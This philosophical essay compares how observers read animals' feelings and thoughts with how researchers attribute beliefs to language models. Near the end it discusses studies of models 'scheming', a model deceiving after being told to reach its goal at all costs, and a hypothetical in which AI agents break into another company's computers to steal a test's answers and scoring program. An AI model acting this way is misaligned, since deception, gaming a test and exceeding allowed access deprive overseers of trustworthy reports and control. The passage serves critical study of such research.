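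Dog owners make a mistake when they say that a dog looks guilty. Alexandra Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, filmed 14 dogs whose owners had forbidden them to take some food and then left the room. In some trials the dog ate the food, and in others the experimenter took it away. Dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners returned and scolded them than when their owners greeted them warmly, whether or not they had eaten the food. The look was most intense in dogs that were scolded although they had obeyed. Horowitz concluded that the look is a fearful response to scolding.

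Owners often say that their dogs look guilty before anyone has found the chewed slipper. Julie Hecht and colleagues (2012) asked owners to judge from a dog's greeting whether it had disobeyed. The owners did better than chance, but they had already seen how the dog behaved in an earlier trial. The owners most likely to be relying on the greeting did no better than chance.

Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action*, tested 96 owners without any scolding. Each owner forbade the dog to take a piece of ham and left the room. The experimenter then either let the dog eat the ham or removed it. In half of each group, the experimenter put ham back in the same place, leaving no sign of a theft. The owner returned, watched the dog in silence for ten seconds and said whether it had eaten the ham. Of the 48 owners whose dogs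 had eaten the ham, 26 said their dog had eaten it, as did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not.

These experiments checked the owners' judgments independently, by whether the dog had taken the food. This can refute the claim that the look reveals a misdeed, but it can't show what the dog feels. An owner who calls a cringing dog guilty may be right that it is uneasy and wrong about why. Ostojić and colleagues add that the experimenter's presence may have made the dogs forget the command. When a dog hesitated, the experimenter tapped the floor beside the ham, which the dog may have taken as permission.

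### One dog in two situations

In *Barking up the wrong tree* (2025), Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne tested how much people rely on a dog's surroundings to judge how it feels. Molinaro filmed her family's dog Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle cross, while her father showed him things he liked, such as his leash, and things he didn't, such as a vacuum cleaner or Molinaro's cat. She then made copies in which Oliver appeared alone on a black background. According to the NZ Herald, hundreds of students rated how he felt. They rated him happier in the pleasant situations when the surroundings were visible, but equally happy in the pleasant and unpleasant ones when they were not.

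This doesn't show that the students ignored how Oliver looked, because he may have looked much the same whatever he was shown. The only check on their judgments was the situation in which Molinaro had filmed him. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* notes that the researchers didn't try to find out what he felt.

The second experiment is better evidence. Molinaro combined footage of the dog, Oliver, reacting to one thing with footage of her father presenting another. She told ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) that people called Oliver agitated when he seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when he did exactly the same thing and seemed to be reacting to his leash. Wynne concedes that people might read their own dogs better, and would probably notice extreme terror.

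Observers are usually sensible to take a dog's surroundings into account, since a leash is a good reason to expect the dog to be pleased. We do the same with people. Faunalytics points out that the same face can seem disgusted beside a dirty nappy and sad in a graveyard. Bavidge and Ground could say that we see a dog's mood in how it behaves *in a situation*, so removing the situation removes part of what we normally see.

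But most of the students in the second experiment wrongly said that they had judged by the dog's behaviour. People often argue for direct perception by saying that they simply see what a dog feels, but the students' mistake shows that this impression is poor evidence of what their judgement depends on.

### Readings that hold up

Some people learn to recognise fear in dogs. In *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs* (2012), more than 2,000 people watched short videos of dogs that specialists had classified as happy or fearful. Almost everyone recognised the happy dogs. People who had never lived with a dog recognised the fearful ones only about 30 per cent of the time, while people who worked with dogs did so over 70 per cent of the time and paid more attention to the ears. Answers were checked against the specialists' opinion, so the experienced viewers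 could have shared the specialists' mistakes. In Molinaro and Wynne's study, by contrast, people who knew dogs better were less likely to say that Oliver was in a bad mood.

Cats' faces are harder to read. *Humans can identify cats' affective states from subtle facial expressions* (2019) showed viewers YouTube clips cropped to the cat's face. The researchers checked the answers against what the cat was doing outside the cropped picture, such as approaching something or trying to get away. Viewers were right on about 12 clips out of 20, where guessing would have given 10.

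People judge how excited an animal is more accurately than whether its state is positive or negative. Hiisivuori, Telkänranta and colleagues found this in *Human recognition of emotional valence and arousal of zoo animals*, when they showed visitors at a Helsinki zoo short clips of macaques, tigers and markhors (wild goats) with the surroundings removed.

Readings of pain are more reliable, partly because researchers can check them better. In 2010, Dale Langford and colleagues published a "grimace scale" for mice. An observer scores five features of a mouse's face, including how tightly the eyes are closed and where the ears are, from 0 to 2. Langford's team filmed mice before and after procedures known to hurt, such as an injection of dilute acid into the abdomen. With high-definition video, observers who didn't know which pictures were taken after the procedure could tell pain from no pain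 with up to 97 per cent accuracy. Morphine lowered the scores, as expected if they measure pain.

Marina Evangelista and colleagues (2019) made a similar scale for cats and tested it on 35 cats that had come to a veterinary hospital and 20 healthy ones. A cat's score is its total points for five features divided by the maximum of 10. A cat that scores above 0.39, which means at least 4 points, probably needs a painkiller. The scores of the cats in pain fell within an hour of treatment. The researchers checked the scores against the cats' medical condition, an established pain test and the effect of the drug.

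In Qualitative Behaviour Assessment, Françoise Wemelsfelder's method for studying farm animals, observers watch the whole animal and describe its manner instead of recording separate features. In one version, each observer makes up a list of words, such as "timid" or "playful", and marks on a line how well each word fits each pig. A statistical procedure then compares how the observers arranged the pigs, without assuming that they mean the same thing by their words. Two observers agree if one's ratings for "nervous" put the pigs in the same order as the other's ratings for "jumpy".

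In 2001 Wemelsfelder and her colleagues reported that observers' descriptions of pigs agreed far more than chance would explain. But this doesn't show that the observers were right about how the pigs felt, since they could all have made the same mistake. In a better test, Kenneth Rutherford and colleagues (2012) gave some pigs a calming drug and others saline, and put them in unfamiliar places. Observers who didn't know which pigs had received the drug described the drugged ones as more confident and curious. The drug might have changed how the pigs moved without changing how they felt, although people use this kind of drug to reduce fear.

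Wemelsfelder's team had already tested the effect of surroundings in 2009, by putting film of the same pigs against an indoor or an outdoor background. Observers ranked the pigs in nearly the same order each time, though the background shifted some scores slightly. These observers were comparing many pigs that behaved differently, while Molinaro's students saw one dog that may not have shown much. The outdoor background was also a weaker hint about a pig's mood than the vacuum cleaner was about the dog's.

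Marcelo Feighelstein and colleagues (2025) filmed 48 sheep before and after surgery and trained a program to tell the two sets of pictures apart by the sheep's faces. They compared the program with four veterinary experts. Their measure was the proportion of random pairs, each with one picture from before surgery and one from after, in which the later picture got the higher pain score. The program beat the experts' scoring of faces by 0.115, or 11.5 more correct pairs in every hundred. The program did not differ significantly from the experts when they scored the sheep's behaviour instead.

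So a sheep's face contains information about pain that trained people often miss. The test again used surgery as its measure of pain, so the program could have picked up something else that surgery changes, such as drowsiness. The result also doesn't help decide whether *people* see pain or infer it, because the program would do equally well either way.

Researchers have fewer good ways to check readings of other moods than readings of pain. *Modifying the attention bias test to assess the emotional state of dogs* (Molinaro, Smith and Crawford-Paz Soldán, 2025) adapted a method from research on farm animals. Owners tried to put their dogs in a good, neutral or bad mood, and the dogs then encountered a fan with coloured streamers, which was unfamiliar and slightly alarming. If mood reliably affects how dogs react to the fan, researchers could use the test to check what people read in a dog's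 face.

### From a mood to a thought

Pain is easier to read from a face than thought is, because a mouse can be in pain without believing anything in particular. When a dog thinks the cat is up the oak, its thought has a specific content, and an observer can learn much less about that content from the dog's face. Pricked ears show that a dog is alert, but they look the same whether it has heard a cat, a fridge door or its owner's car.

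To find out what the dog is alert to, we have to watch what it looks at, approaches and searches. A dog that is afraid of the vacuum cleaner but not of the man holding it will back away from the machine when someone else brings it in, and stay put when the man comes in without it. A dog that looks up into the oak probably thinks something is up there. Where a dog looks is part of its posture, so expression can't be sharply separated from the rest of behaviour, but we could not have learned about the tree from the ears and mouth alone.

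Some movements do show an exact content. Spaulding describes the dance that a honeybee performs in the dark hive after finding nectar. The length of the dance corresponds to the nectar's distance, and its angle to the nectar's direction relative to the sun. The bee adjusts the angle as the sun moves. An observer who knows the code can work out roughly where the nectar is. Hutto denies that the bees represent anything and says that the dance simply guides them, but the observer can read the location on either view, because the dance's length and angle vary with it. Apart from the direction of the dog's gaze, nothing in its face or wagging tail varies in this way with where the cat is.

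Facial expression is more useful for telling which attitude an animal has than for telling how it thinks of what it sees. Two dogs may stare at the same cat, one with a loose body and a low, sweeping tail, the other stiff and silent. We would expect the first to want a game and the second to want a fight, though we can't tell from either dog's face what it takes the cat to be. A chatbot can type that it is delighted without having any posture or facial expression, so its emotional words need a different treatment.

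A change of expression can also help an observer narrow down what an animal is thinking, if it comes at the right moment. Suppose a dog hears steps on the path, runs to the door and stands there wagging its tail. It might be expecting its master, or anyone at all. The door opens, the postman comes in, and the dog's tail drops. If it greets visitors happily on other days, it had probably expected somebody else. To infer this, an observer needs to know about the steps, the door and the postman as well as the tail.

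Bavidge and Ground think an animal's state of mind is only as definite as the range of expressive behaviour it belongs to, so it would be wrong to ask for more exactness than that behaviour provides. In their view, most dogs can't express any difference between expecting their master and expecting the man who brings the food. Someone who wants to know which the dog expects could have another member of the family feed it for a few weeks, then watch its tail when the master comes home and when the new feeder does.

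## What the behaviour of language models shows

If a dog's tail drops when the postman walks in, we learn something about whom it was expecting. A language model has no posture, facial expression or gaze to observe. Nearly all its behaviour is verbal, and it learned the words it uses from people writing about their own thoughts and feelings.

Unlike a dog, a model can answer questions about what it thinks, but its answers are weaker evidence than a person's. A child cries in pain before it learns to say that it is in pain, and the words later take the place of the crying. A model's words don't replace any earlier behaviour of this kind, so when it types that it is delighted, we have no reason to treat the words as an expression of delight, as we would a dog's wagging tail.

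Language models can play a part on request, but no one can tell a dog to act as if the cat were up the maple. Developers can train a model to talk like a bank clerk, and a user can turn the clerk into a pirate with one sentence. The argument from analogy is also weak for models, because they don't share our ancestors, nerves and needs as dogs do. An observer therefore has to look for the best explanation of what a model does. One alternative to attributing thoughts, which hardly arises with dogs, is that the model is producing what a person would have written.

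### The gaming problem

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations in which the company's model LaMDA generated statements that it was aware of its own existence and sometimes felt happy or sad. Shevlin (2026) recounts the episode in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* and explains that such statements are weak evidence of awareness or feeling, because people often write about their feelings and a system trained on their writing will produce similar statements whether or not it feels anything.

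A language model can behave as if it feels pain because it has learned from human writing how people in pain behave. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. Researchers who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for behaviour that pain would explain. Hermit crabs that get a small electric shock are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the shell. Unlike the crabs, a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of this experiment, and on many stories in which people put up with pain for the sake of something else. In 2024 Geoff Keeling and colleagues had models play a game for points and told them that the highest-scoring option would cause pain. Some of the models gave up points once the instructions described the pain as bad enough. They may have been reproducing what characters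 in stories do, so the result doesn't show whether they felt pain.

Belief may not have the same problem. Someone can imitate a person in pain perfectly and feel fine. But suppose a woman imitates someone who knows the way to York station. She gives the right directions from any street, notices when roadworks block the route and corrects strangers who have it wrong. Anyone who can do all that knows the way, so she knows it too. For dispositionalists and interpretivists who go by behaviour alone, imitating all the behaviour that goes with a belief is one way of having that belief.

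A model can still imitate part of the pattern. It may state an opinion because it sounds good, then choose as if it held the opposite one. Or it may pass a famous test, such as the one about the banana in the wrong box, because its training data included hundreds of versions with the answers. Researchers can guard against this by inventing new tests and by observing what a model does with its tools. These precautions won't satisfy Smithies, who thinks believing involves feeling convinced, or Fodor, who thinks the right behaviour could come from the wrong machinery, as it does in Block's machine.

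### What answering a question requires

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that the case for attributing beliefs to models is much simpler than most philosophers suppose. They make it in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, summarise the argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can reliably tell when someone is answering a question, and they find that language models answer questions.
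2. Nothing can answer a question without having beliefs and intentions that make sense of its doing so.
3. So language models have beliefs and intentions.

The argument doesn't depend on a theory of what belief is or on examining the model's internals. The people at the window reason similarly when they see the dog bark up the oak.

The argument's weak point is the word "answer". A satnav tells drivers to turn left, and few of them conclude that it believes anything. Perhaps "tells" has a thin sense that covers satnavs and a richer one that requires beliefs. If "answers" also has two senses, a critic can accept the first premise in the thin sense and the second in the rich one, and the conclusion won't follow. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a model does far more than a satnav, since it asks what the user meant, admits mistakes and changes its suggestions. That is a good reply, but it depends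 on the details of what models do, so observing that they answer questions is no longer enough to support the conclusion.

### Attempts to explain the behaviour away

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) start from the similar thought that if a pen friend of many years turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to conclude from that alone that it had never had a mind. They think we should attribute some mental states to language models unless we find a good reason not to, and examine two reasons sceptics often give.

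Language models fail at some tasks that ought to be easy for them. A pupil who does well in her own teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses in everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic. Models have made many mistakes of this sort. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave the same answer to a version in which the mother had died in the crash.

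Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a mistake that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Other failures come from how models receive text. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as single letters. So one failure seldom proves that a model lacks an ability. A large number of failures might, but sceptics and believers will disagree about how large, since a theory that requires belief to have every quirk of human belief will exclude models from the start.

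Sceptics' common description of a language model, that it just predicts the next word, is too broad to show that beliefs have nothing left to explain. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is doing a sum, and a system could learn arithmetic because that helps it predict. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that developers first trained a model to predict words, that this is all it does. The description also fits any output, so we can't use it to work out which answers a model will get right.

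Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of experience. Training on people's accounts of their feelings plausibly explains everything a model says about its own feelings, so there is no need to suppose that it has them. This agrees with Birch and Andrews. In practice, a model's statement that it is sad is much weaker evidence of sadness than its consistent use of a fact is of belief.

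Grzankowski and colleagues call their position "modest inflationism". They would attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but are much more cautious about consciousness. They argue partly from how many people already talk about models this way, which they take as evidence of what words like "belief" mean. That evidence is weaker than they suggest. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed that a chatbot was conscious. If popular opinion about whether models are conscious goes so far beyond the evidence, it is a poor guide to whether they have beliefs.

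### Machines, actors and small minds

Shevlin uses the label "mindless machines" for the view that attributing mental states to models is always false and a bad idea. He replies with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. We can explain a person's ability to tell hot from cold by its purpose, by the steps that compare signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves that carry out those steps. None of these explanations makes the others redundant. By the same reasoning, describing a model's arithmetic doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

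But the inner workings matter for some mental states. About 4 per cent of people report that they have little or no mental imagery, yet they can judge accurately whether two drawings show the same object turned round. We say that they do this *without* imagery because we reserve that word for a particular way of doing it. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and thinks belief is "shallow" by comparison. If a friend never eats meat and campaigns against farms, we say he believes that eating meat is wrong, without asking what his brain is like. A representationalist will object that belief is deep too, so the distinction restates the dispute more than it settles it. Still, the distinction explains why someone might sensibly credit a model with beliefs but not with nausea.

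Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then predict what it will say from the character's beliefs and wishes, without supposing that the machine shares them. This works well for some of the stranger things models have said. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let a Claude model run a small shop in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and announced that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These remarks fit the character of a human shopkeeper, though the model had no body and could do neither.

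Shanahan and his colleagues leave open whether models have real mental states as well as playing roles. Shevlin considers the stronger view that models only play roles. He points out that an actor who plays an angry man really intends to sound angry, and this intention explains why the performance is coherent. If a model has no intentions, its performance needs another explanation. One possibility is that it arises like the drawings in a Surrealist party game, in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a corner of it. The result can be striking although nobody designed it. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than it fits assistants that look things up, take in what they find and work with other systems.

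A model also differs from an actor in that it can do the work of the character it plays. A model playing a programmer writes programs that run, whereas an actor playing a doctor doesn't cure anybody. If the model finds a faulty line, repairs it and tests the repair, it has done everything that someone who believed the line was faulty would have done about it. Calling this a role therefore doesn't make much difference to what we should expect the model to do.

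Shevlin prefers to see models as "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions and perhaps little else. He thinks states can be more or less like human beliefs in several respects, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine and how much feeling goes with them. Human beliefs vary in these respects too. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't ask where the real relative went. A model's belief about train times might combine freely with its other beliefs and carry no feeling, while a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to chess. Shevlin sets aside whether the model's states really mean anything, so his conclusion won't persuade anyone who thinks they don't.

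### Answers that shift

A user asks a model whether she should take a job abroad and gets a yes. She asks again in slightly different words and gets a no. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Similarly, if a dog ran to the oak or the maple depending on who was watching, we would have little reason to say where it thought the cat was.

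One reply is that the model has a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves it. This could be true, but the same goal could explain either a yes or a no, so it is a useful explanation only if we can say in advance which answer will please the user. Another reply treats each conversation as a separate agent. For example, the agent in one conversation might want to win at chess, while the agent in another writes poems and has no aims involving chess. Each agent's goals may be steady enough for the length of its conversation.

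David Chalmers helps to separate these questions in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that a system "quasi-believes" something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, a view he calls quasi-interpretivism. Davidson and Dennett held that a creature we can interpret in this way *has* the belief, though Davidson added some conditions. Chalmers leaves open whether it does. A representationalist and an interpretivist can therefore agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France, while disagreeing about what else real belief requires. Schwitzgebel's belief* serves a similar purpose, but he meant it chiefly to set aside consciousness.

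The proposal also requires us to say what has the quasi-belief. One network may be talking to a million people at once, as a pirate to some and a bank clerk to others, and no single interpretation would make sense of all its behaviour. Chalmers looks for a candidate closer to the single conversation. Such a believer may last only half an hour, which doesn't prevent it from having beliefs but does leave less behaviour to interpret.

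Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether models do enough to count as acting. They do not think it matters that most of what models do is produce text, since a person who acted only by typing could still have beliefs. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An older ChatGPT model proposed more generous splits if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results as a hint of planning, though the earlier rounds may have influenced the later text without any planning.

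Agents that write software are better evidence. They divide a large job into parts, test their code and change the plan when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein have three doubts about them: the user supplies the goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and its tendencies come from several rounds of training and instruction that may conflict. The doubt about goals seems the weakest, because an employee who gets her task from her boss still intends to finish it. The lack of memory is partly a design choice, and some products now keep notes about each user. The mixture of tendencies is harder to dismiss, since it might mean that no single set of desires fits what the agent does. Goldstein and Levinstein judge the evidence for stable dispositions to act to be inconclusive.

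### Believing and accepting

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished accepting a claim from believing it. A barrister, for example, may accept her client's innocence for the purposes of the trial, and build her whole case on it, without believing it. Friedman and Duede use this distinction to explain why a probe can't show what a model believes.

Suppose a probe finds a mark inside a model that goes with sentences the model treats as true. Sentences it accepts only for the task in hand may carry the same mark. They also guide what the model writes, turn up in every subject and have to fit together reasonably well, so they can pass most of the tests that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. The barrister, unlike a believer, drops her assumption when she goes home, and she might not lend her client money. Beliefs stay much the same from one setting to another and change with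 the evidence, while what we accept depends on what is at stake. A single reading of the model's inner state doesn't show this difference. Researchers could take many readings in different settings, but which settings to compare is a question about behaviour.

Friedman and Duede think of a model's surroundings as a conversation, in a broad sense that includes any tools it can use. They name four things that researchers can vary:

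- the training that fixed the model's settings, and the standing instructions its developers give it
- the prompt, including its wording, its order and whether it asks, argues or tries to provoke
- the tools the model can use, such as a search engine or an email account
- the history of the conversation so far, which the model reads along with each new message

Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions on topics such as banning single-use plastics, and then had them use a software tool to make a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Next, the models debated the subject or read about it. When the researchers repeated the question and the choice, the models' answers and choices had often changed. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful even if models have no beliefs, because users learn from it that a long conversation can change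 what a model will do.

### A test of one belief

To test for a single belief, researchers could use a model that arranges visits to a museum. One morning the model reads an engineer's note that the lift is broken. It may come to believe this, accept it only for the morning's work, or go along with whatever the person it is talking to seems to think. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would repeat the morning several hundred times, changing one thing at a time. They would record which rooms the model books and pay less attention to what it says about the lift.

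In some runs the standing instructions tell the model to be cheerful and never to mention faults. A model that believes the lift is broken might then keep quiet about it, but would still book a visitor in a wheelchair into a room on the ground floor. The researchers also vary the prompt, so that one visitor asks in French and another only mentions that her grandmother uses a wheelchair and loves the clocks on the second floor. In other runs the model gets a new tool for sending messages to the porters. If it asks them to carry a heavy exhibit upstairs, it has used the fact about the lift in a way that nobody suggested. The researchers can also compare versions of the model from before and after its last round of training, if they have them.

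The history of the conversation separates the three explanations best. The table gives what each would lead us to expect.

| Change | The model believes the lift is broken | It accepts this for one task | It goes along with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user insists, without evidence, that the lift works | Goes on avoiding the lift | Goes on avoiding it | Starts using it |
| The engineer writes that the lift is mended | Starts using it | May avoid it until the task is over | Waits for the user's view |
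| A new task begins, with the old note still in view | Goes on avoiding it | May start using it | Follows the new user |

To check that they would recognise acceptance, the researchers can tell the model in some runs to *assume*, for a planning exercise, that the lift is broken. The model should go back to using the lift when the exercise ends.

They should also change what is at stake. Let *c* be the model's confidence that the lift is broken. A sensible planner avoids the lift if

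*c* × (cost of wrongly relying on it) > (1 − *c*) × (cost of needlessly avoiding it).

Suppose that avoiding the lift needlessly would be five times as bad as wrongly relying on it, because a large party would have to cancel. The planner should then avoid it only if *c* is above 5/6. If wrongly relying on it would be five times as bad instead, anything above 1/6 is enough. A model that is 95 per cent confident will avoid the lift in both cases. One that avoids it only when stranding a visitor would be the worse mistake may be unsure, or may just be acting cautiously. Researchers can tell these apart by trying many ratios between the two harms in several different tasks. An unsure believer should switch its choice at about the same ratio each time, whereas the point at which a model stops *accepting* something can vary between tasks. This assumes that the model weighs the mistakes as the researchers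 describe them. They would have to test that separately, because choices alone don't determine beliefs and desires.

Friedman and Duede want tests to be "severe", a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A model would almost certainly fail a severe test if the hypothesis were false. No single run at the museum is severe, because a model could avoid the lift by matching the words "lift" and "broken", but the whole set comes much closer. The runs should also look like ordinary work, because some models may behave differently when they detect a test. If a model passed, a dispositionalist who judges by behaviour would say that it believes the lift is broken, and Schwitzgebel would say at least that it believes* this. A representationalist would have good reason to look for the inner record of the lift.

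### Scheming and signing apes

Some researchers make bolder claims about motives, reporting that models *scheme*, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, was famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have remarked on the water and then on the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

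Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming risk the same mistakes. They criticise these studies for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking control conditions and using words such as "scheming" without a clear theory of what would count. If a model deceives someone after being told to reach its goal no matter what, we need to know what it does without that instruction, because the instruction may have prompted the deception, as Nim's teachers prompted his signs. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because the danger could be real, and they don't claim that models can't scheme. The comparison with Nim is limited because his signs mostly got him food and hugs, while a model with tools can do serious damage whether or not "scheming" is the right word for what it does.

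Motives can be hard to infer. In an imagined case, hundreds of AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills break into another company's computers, which hold the test's answers and its scoring program. Investigators can read the agents' written reasoning and the messages they sent one another. The agents may have wanted to steal the answers, or they may have wanted to find out how the scoring works.

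The break-in alone can't show whether the agents wanted to understand the scoring or to get the answers, because either motive would explain it. An agent's motive would show more in what it looks for once inside and whether it stops after finding some answers. The agents' written reasoning helps, but Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of how they reach their answers are often misleading. Messages between agents are somewhat better evidence if other agents acted on them. Even so, hundreds of agents that read one another's messages are not independent sources, because one early message could have influenced many of them. Investigators who decided that the agents were mainly curious about the scoring would have to hold that view tentatively. The view would still be useful, even if the investigators took no position on what the agents felt, because an agent that wants to understand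 the scoring will probably behave differently next time from one that wants the answers.

### What it would mean for a model to do well

If models have desires, it may be possible to harm them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider this possibility for "language agents", which combine a language model with a written memory and a planning routine. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a simulated village of such agents. One agent's description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the village inviting the others, asked what they would like to do and worked their suggestions into its plans.

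Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories would credit this agent with a desire. It tends to do what would bring the party about, and wanting the party best explains its many conversations. The agent even seems to meet Fodor's conditions, because its memory contains English sentences that describe what it wants and affect what it does. On one popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what she wants, which would mean that things can go well or badly for the agent.

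Philosophers who think wellbeing depends on pleasure and pain can resist this conclusion, since the agent may feel neither. So can those who distinguish being disposed to pursue something from being attracted to it. The man with the chip in his brain turns on every radio he sees, but doing so does him no good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that his case is abnormal, and that an agent that reasons towards its goals in the normal way might count as attracted to what it pursues. They also deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. If they are right, someone who shuts down the village on 13 February does the agent a small wrong. But if wellbeing requires feeling, even skilful party planning gives us no reason to think the shutdown wrongs the agent.
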